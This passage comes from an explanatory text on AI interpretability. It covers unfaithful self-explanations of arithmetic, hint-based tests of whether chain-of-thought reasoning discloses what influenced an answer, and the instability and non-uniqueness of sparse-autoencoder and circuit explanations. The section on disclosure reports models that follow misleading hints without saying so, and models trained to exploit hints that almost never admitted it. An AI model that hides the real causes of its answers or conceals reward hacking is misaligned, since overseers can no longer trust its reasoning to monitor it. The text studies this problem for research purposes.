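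- The other used only the last digits. The model had memorised the table of one-digit sums, so a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gave a sum ending in 5.

The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The model's own account is a good justification, since anyone who follows it will get 95, but it doesn't describe how the model reached that answer.

Outputs alone would hardly reveal this. Even the errors could look alike. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, and so would a model that combined the correct last digit with a rough estimate of 89.

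The other tests are more informative. Anthropic found that the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in text that contains no explicit sums. In one example, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model's prediction changed to 1998. The two-route account predicts this change in the last digit, while the model's explanation about carrying doesn't include such a feature.

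Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a different process. If so, there is little reason to expect its explanation to match its method. The same presumably applies to any skill that people often explain in writing but that a network learns by a different process.

### How often models disclose what influenced them

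Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, would be a very convenient translation if it were faithful. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested it with hints, and later studies have used much the same procedure:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours it.
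3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young then tested 12 newer or comparable models with downloadable parameters on 498 questions, which produced 10,276 switches to the hinted answer. The models disclosed the hint in 69.7% of these cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size made little difference, but the kind of hint made a lot:

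| What the hint claimed | Disclosed |
|---|---|
| The model itself chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% |

The figures don't show that models became more honest between the two studies. Young also retested DeepSeek-R1 and got a disclosure rate of 74.8% instead of 39%, but Young's hints were more explicit, the criterion for disclosure was broader, and the company running the model may have updated it. A second way of marking the same answers, which began by searching for phrases such as "the professor said", gave 94.8%. Much of the gap comes from the difference between mentioning a hint and admitting to relying on it. A disclosure rate therefore means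 little without the wording of the hints and the method of marking. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) reports that the position of a hint matters too.

The procedure also counts every switch to the hinted answer as an effect of the hint. On a hard question, a model might have switched without the hint, in which case it has no influence from the hint to disclose.

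Readers who see only the final answer learn much less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint. Someone reading only the answers would have missed more than half of the cases. In 11.8% of the cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint.

A more direct test changes the reasoning itself. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted thoughts such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into models' reasoning, and the models' answers changed accordingly. But when asked to explain their answers, the models rarely mentioned the inserted thought, and almost never did when it was extreme. A chain of thought can therefore help cause an answer even when the model's later explanation of that answer is unfaithful.

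Some researchers object that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. ISO/IEC's definition partly supports them, because it requires a rationale to identify at least one cause, not all of them. Reasoning that describes some real causes but omits the hint is incomplete, which is a different fault from describing causes that had no effect. But the omitted cause may be the only one that matters to someone monitoring a model for misbehaviour. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues trained models with rewards for exploiting hints, the models disclosed that they were doing so less than 2% of the time.

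### Different features from the same network

More than one translation may pass every test. Sparse autoencoders describe a layer's activations as a sum of a few features. Their training starts from random numbers, so researchers can train several on the same network and compare the results.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in those starting numbers. They found the best overall pairing of the features in two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if the two features had closely matching directions. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, only 30% were shared. On a much smaller model the figure was 42%, and when they compared nine autoencoders for that model, about 35% of the features in each still appeared in none of the others. Many of the unshared features had clear meanings, such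 as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An auditor who trained only one autoencoder could not tell which readable features it had missed.

The result depends partly on the type of autoencoder, and an older type gave more consistent features. There is also good reason to doubt the more pessimistic reading. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model. On average, a feature from one autoencoder reappeared in about 75% of the others. Most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never, and the stable ones mattered far more for rebuilding the activations and predicting the next token. The unstable ones more often responded to word fragments or punctuation.

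Taken together, the unstable features also covered much the same region of activation space in each autoencoder. The earlier example of two neurons that compute m + d and m − d shows how this can happen. One description of that layer could list missed payments and debts, and another could list their sum and difference. The two lists share no features but contain the same information. This makes the disagreement less alarming, although a reader still gets a different list of words from each autoencoder. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reaches a related conclusion, that autoencoders can behave similarly without having reproducible features.

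### Readable features in networks that have learned nothing

A feature can also be readable without revealing anything the network learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on language models of up to 7 billion parameters with sparse autoencoders trained on copies of those models with random parameters. A language model described each feature, and researchers scored the description by whether it helped a language model tell where the feature was active. In many settings, the features of the random networks scored about as well as those of the trained ones.

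This happens because text already has structure, and a random network passes much of it on, just as an untrained layer of the loan network keeps all the information about an applicant. A feature in a random network that is active on the word "percent" is easy to describe correctly, but the description is of the text rather than of anything the network learned in training.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores didn't reflect. In trained models, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts. In the random models, they mostly continued to respond to one or a few tokens. The trained models' features may therefore be meaningful, but the experiment shows that an accurate description of when a feature is active isn't enough to establish this, and that an untrained copy of the network is a useful control.

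Another check is to build activations from known features and see whether an autoencoder finds them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) mixed 3,200 invented features, some much rarer than others, into activations of only 100 numbers. All four types of autoencoder captured about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost entirely the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong features. Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so those may be easier or harder to take apart than these.

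### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to methods for explaining neural networks, calling a method identifiable if its criteria accept only one explanation of a given behaviour.

They tested this on networks small enough for a computer to search exhaustively. One of them had to decide whether two binary digits differ, which is the same task as reading the clerk's two-digit code for repayments and defaults. There are several ways to do it, including these two:

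- Check whether at least one digit is 1, and whether both are. The digits differ if the first check succeeds and the second fails.
- Check whether the digits are 1 and 0, and whether they are 0 and 1. The digits differ if either check succeeds.

Both methods always give the right answer, but their intermediate steps differ. If both digits are 1, both checks succeed in the first method and fail in the second. This raises the question of which method the network uses.

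The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers by themselves. They found 85, which allowed an average of about 536 consistent readings each of what their neurons compute, or more than 45,000 in all. They then started from just two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched the algorithms' steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. These explanations satisfied nearly every familiar criterion but did not show which method the network uses.

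As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one.

This is less damaging for large models than it looks. The task has only four possible inputs, apart from small amounts of noise, so there are few chances to show that an explanation is wrong. A language model has to use the same parts for a huge variety of inputs, which should rule out many explanations. The experiments offer some support for this, since training a network on several tasks at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations. But Méloux and colleagues reasonably reply that someone would have to show that the problem goes away at larger scale. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

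### Matching any network to any algorithm

Intervention tests often rely on a standard called causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if its steps can be mapped to the network's activations so that changing a step has the same effect on the output as changing the matching activations. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, which use weighted sums of activations, but the definition also permits nonlinear ones.

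Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, almost any network matches almost any algorithm. The map may then be any reversible function of a layer's activations, however complicated. The main assumptions are mild:

- The network and the algorithm give the same outputs for the inputs in question.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every hidden layer, so the network never completely loses track of its input.
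- In every hidden layer, some activations lead to each possible output.

Informally, this is because activations that differ for every input identify the input, like a serial number. An unrestricted map can use them to look up the input, run the algorithm itself, and then choose activations that make the network produce the required output. The algorithm is in the map, much as an overly powerful probe can learn a task that the network never did.

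The researchers also tested this on untrained language models. The task was to complete sentences such as "Priya and Tom were in the kitchen, and Tom handed the salt to" with the right name. Untrained models can't do this, but with complicated enough maps, the models matched an algorithm for the task in 100% of the intervention tests. A perfect score on an intervention test can therefore be worthless if the map is powerful enough.

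Restricting the map to linear functions makes the test informative again, because the map can then find only what the network already represents in a simple form. But the restriction assumes that networks represent information linearly, and there is strong evidence that they represent some concepts in other ways, which a linear test would miss. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in the map, which is the dilemma in their title.

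They found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training progressed, which suggests a partial solution. Researchers could report how complicated a map the trained model needs and compare it with the map an untrained copy needs. The Othello experiments do well by this standard, because a linear probe was enough for the trained network, while more powerful probes did badly on an untrained one.

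### When a partial translation is enough

A translation doesn't always have to be the only correct one. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation might only have to help someone predict or control a system. Classical mechanics has two standard formulations that describe the world in different terms but give the same predictions, so physicists use whichever is more convenient. Paulo and Belrose similarly recommend treating an autoencoder's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a full list of what the model uses.

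Requiring only that a translation be useful for some purpose lowers the standard but makes it easier to check. The translation should be more useful than a simpler method for the same purpose, and researchers can measure whether it is.

Sparse autoencoders have often done badly in such comparisons. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary ones with weakened versions that kept part of the autoencoder at or near random values. The weakened versions scored 0.69 out of 1 for picking out known concepts, compared with 0.72 for the ordinary ones. For changing one fact without disturbing others, the weakened versions scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72. The result is less striking for one weakened version, because training could still turn each of its features' directions by up to 37 degrees. But Korznikov and colleagues also cite several studies in which autoencoders did poorly on practical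 tasks, and Shone and Dunlap's readable neurons usually did worse than ordinary classifiers too.

Other comparisons favour methods that examine a model's internals. Activation oracles did at least as well as every other method on most kinds of task, and natural language autoencoders helped researchers trace Claude's Russian answers to faulty training data. A classifier needs labelled examples of what it should find, and nobody would have labelled examples of a fault they hadn't thought of. Translations therefore seem most useful for suggesting what to look for, even if many of the suggestions are false, because people can check each one by other means. The evidence for this is still mostly a few successes, and researchers are more likely to publish those than searches that found nothing.

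The bank's regulator wants to know how the network treats people who have recently changed jobs, and can find out by changing only the time in the job and comparing the outputs. For the applicant with two missed payments and debts of 60% of income, the sixteen-parameter network outputs 63% after three years in the job and 75% for someone who has just started. The regulator can repeat this for any other combination of debts and missed payments without looking at the network's parameters. With three inputs, a few thousand runs would cover nearly every realistic case. If the bank's real model used three hundred inputs, nobody could try all the combinations, but even a partial translation could be useful if it showed the regulator which ones to try.
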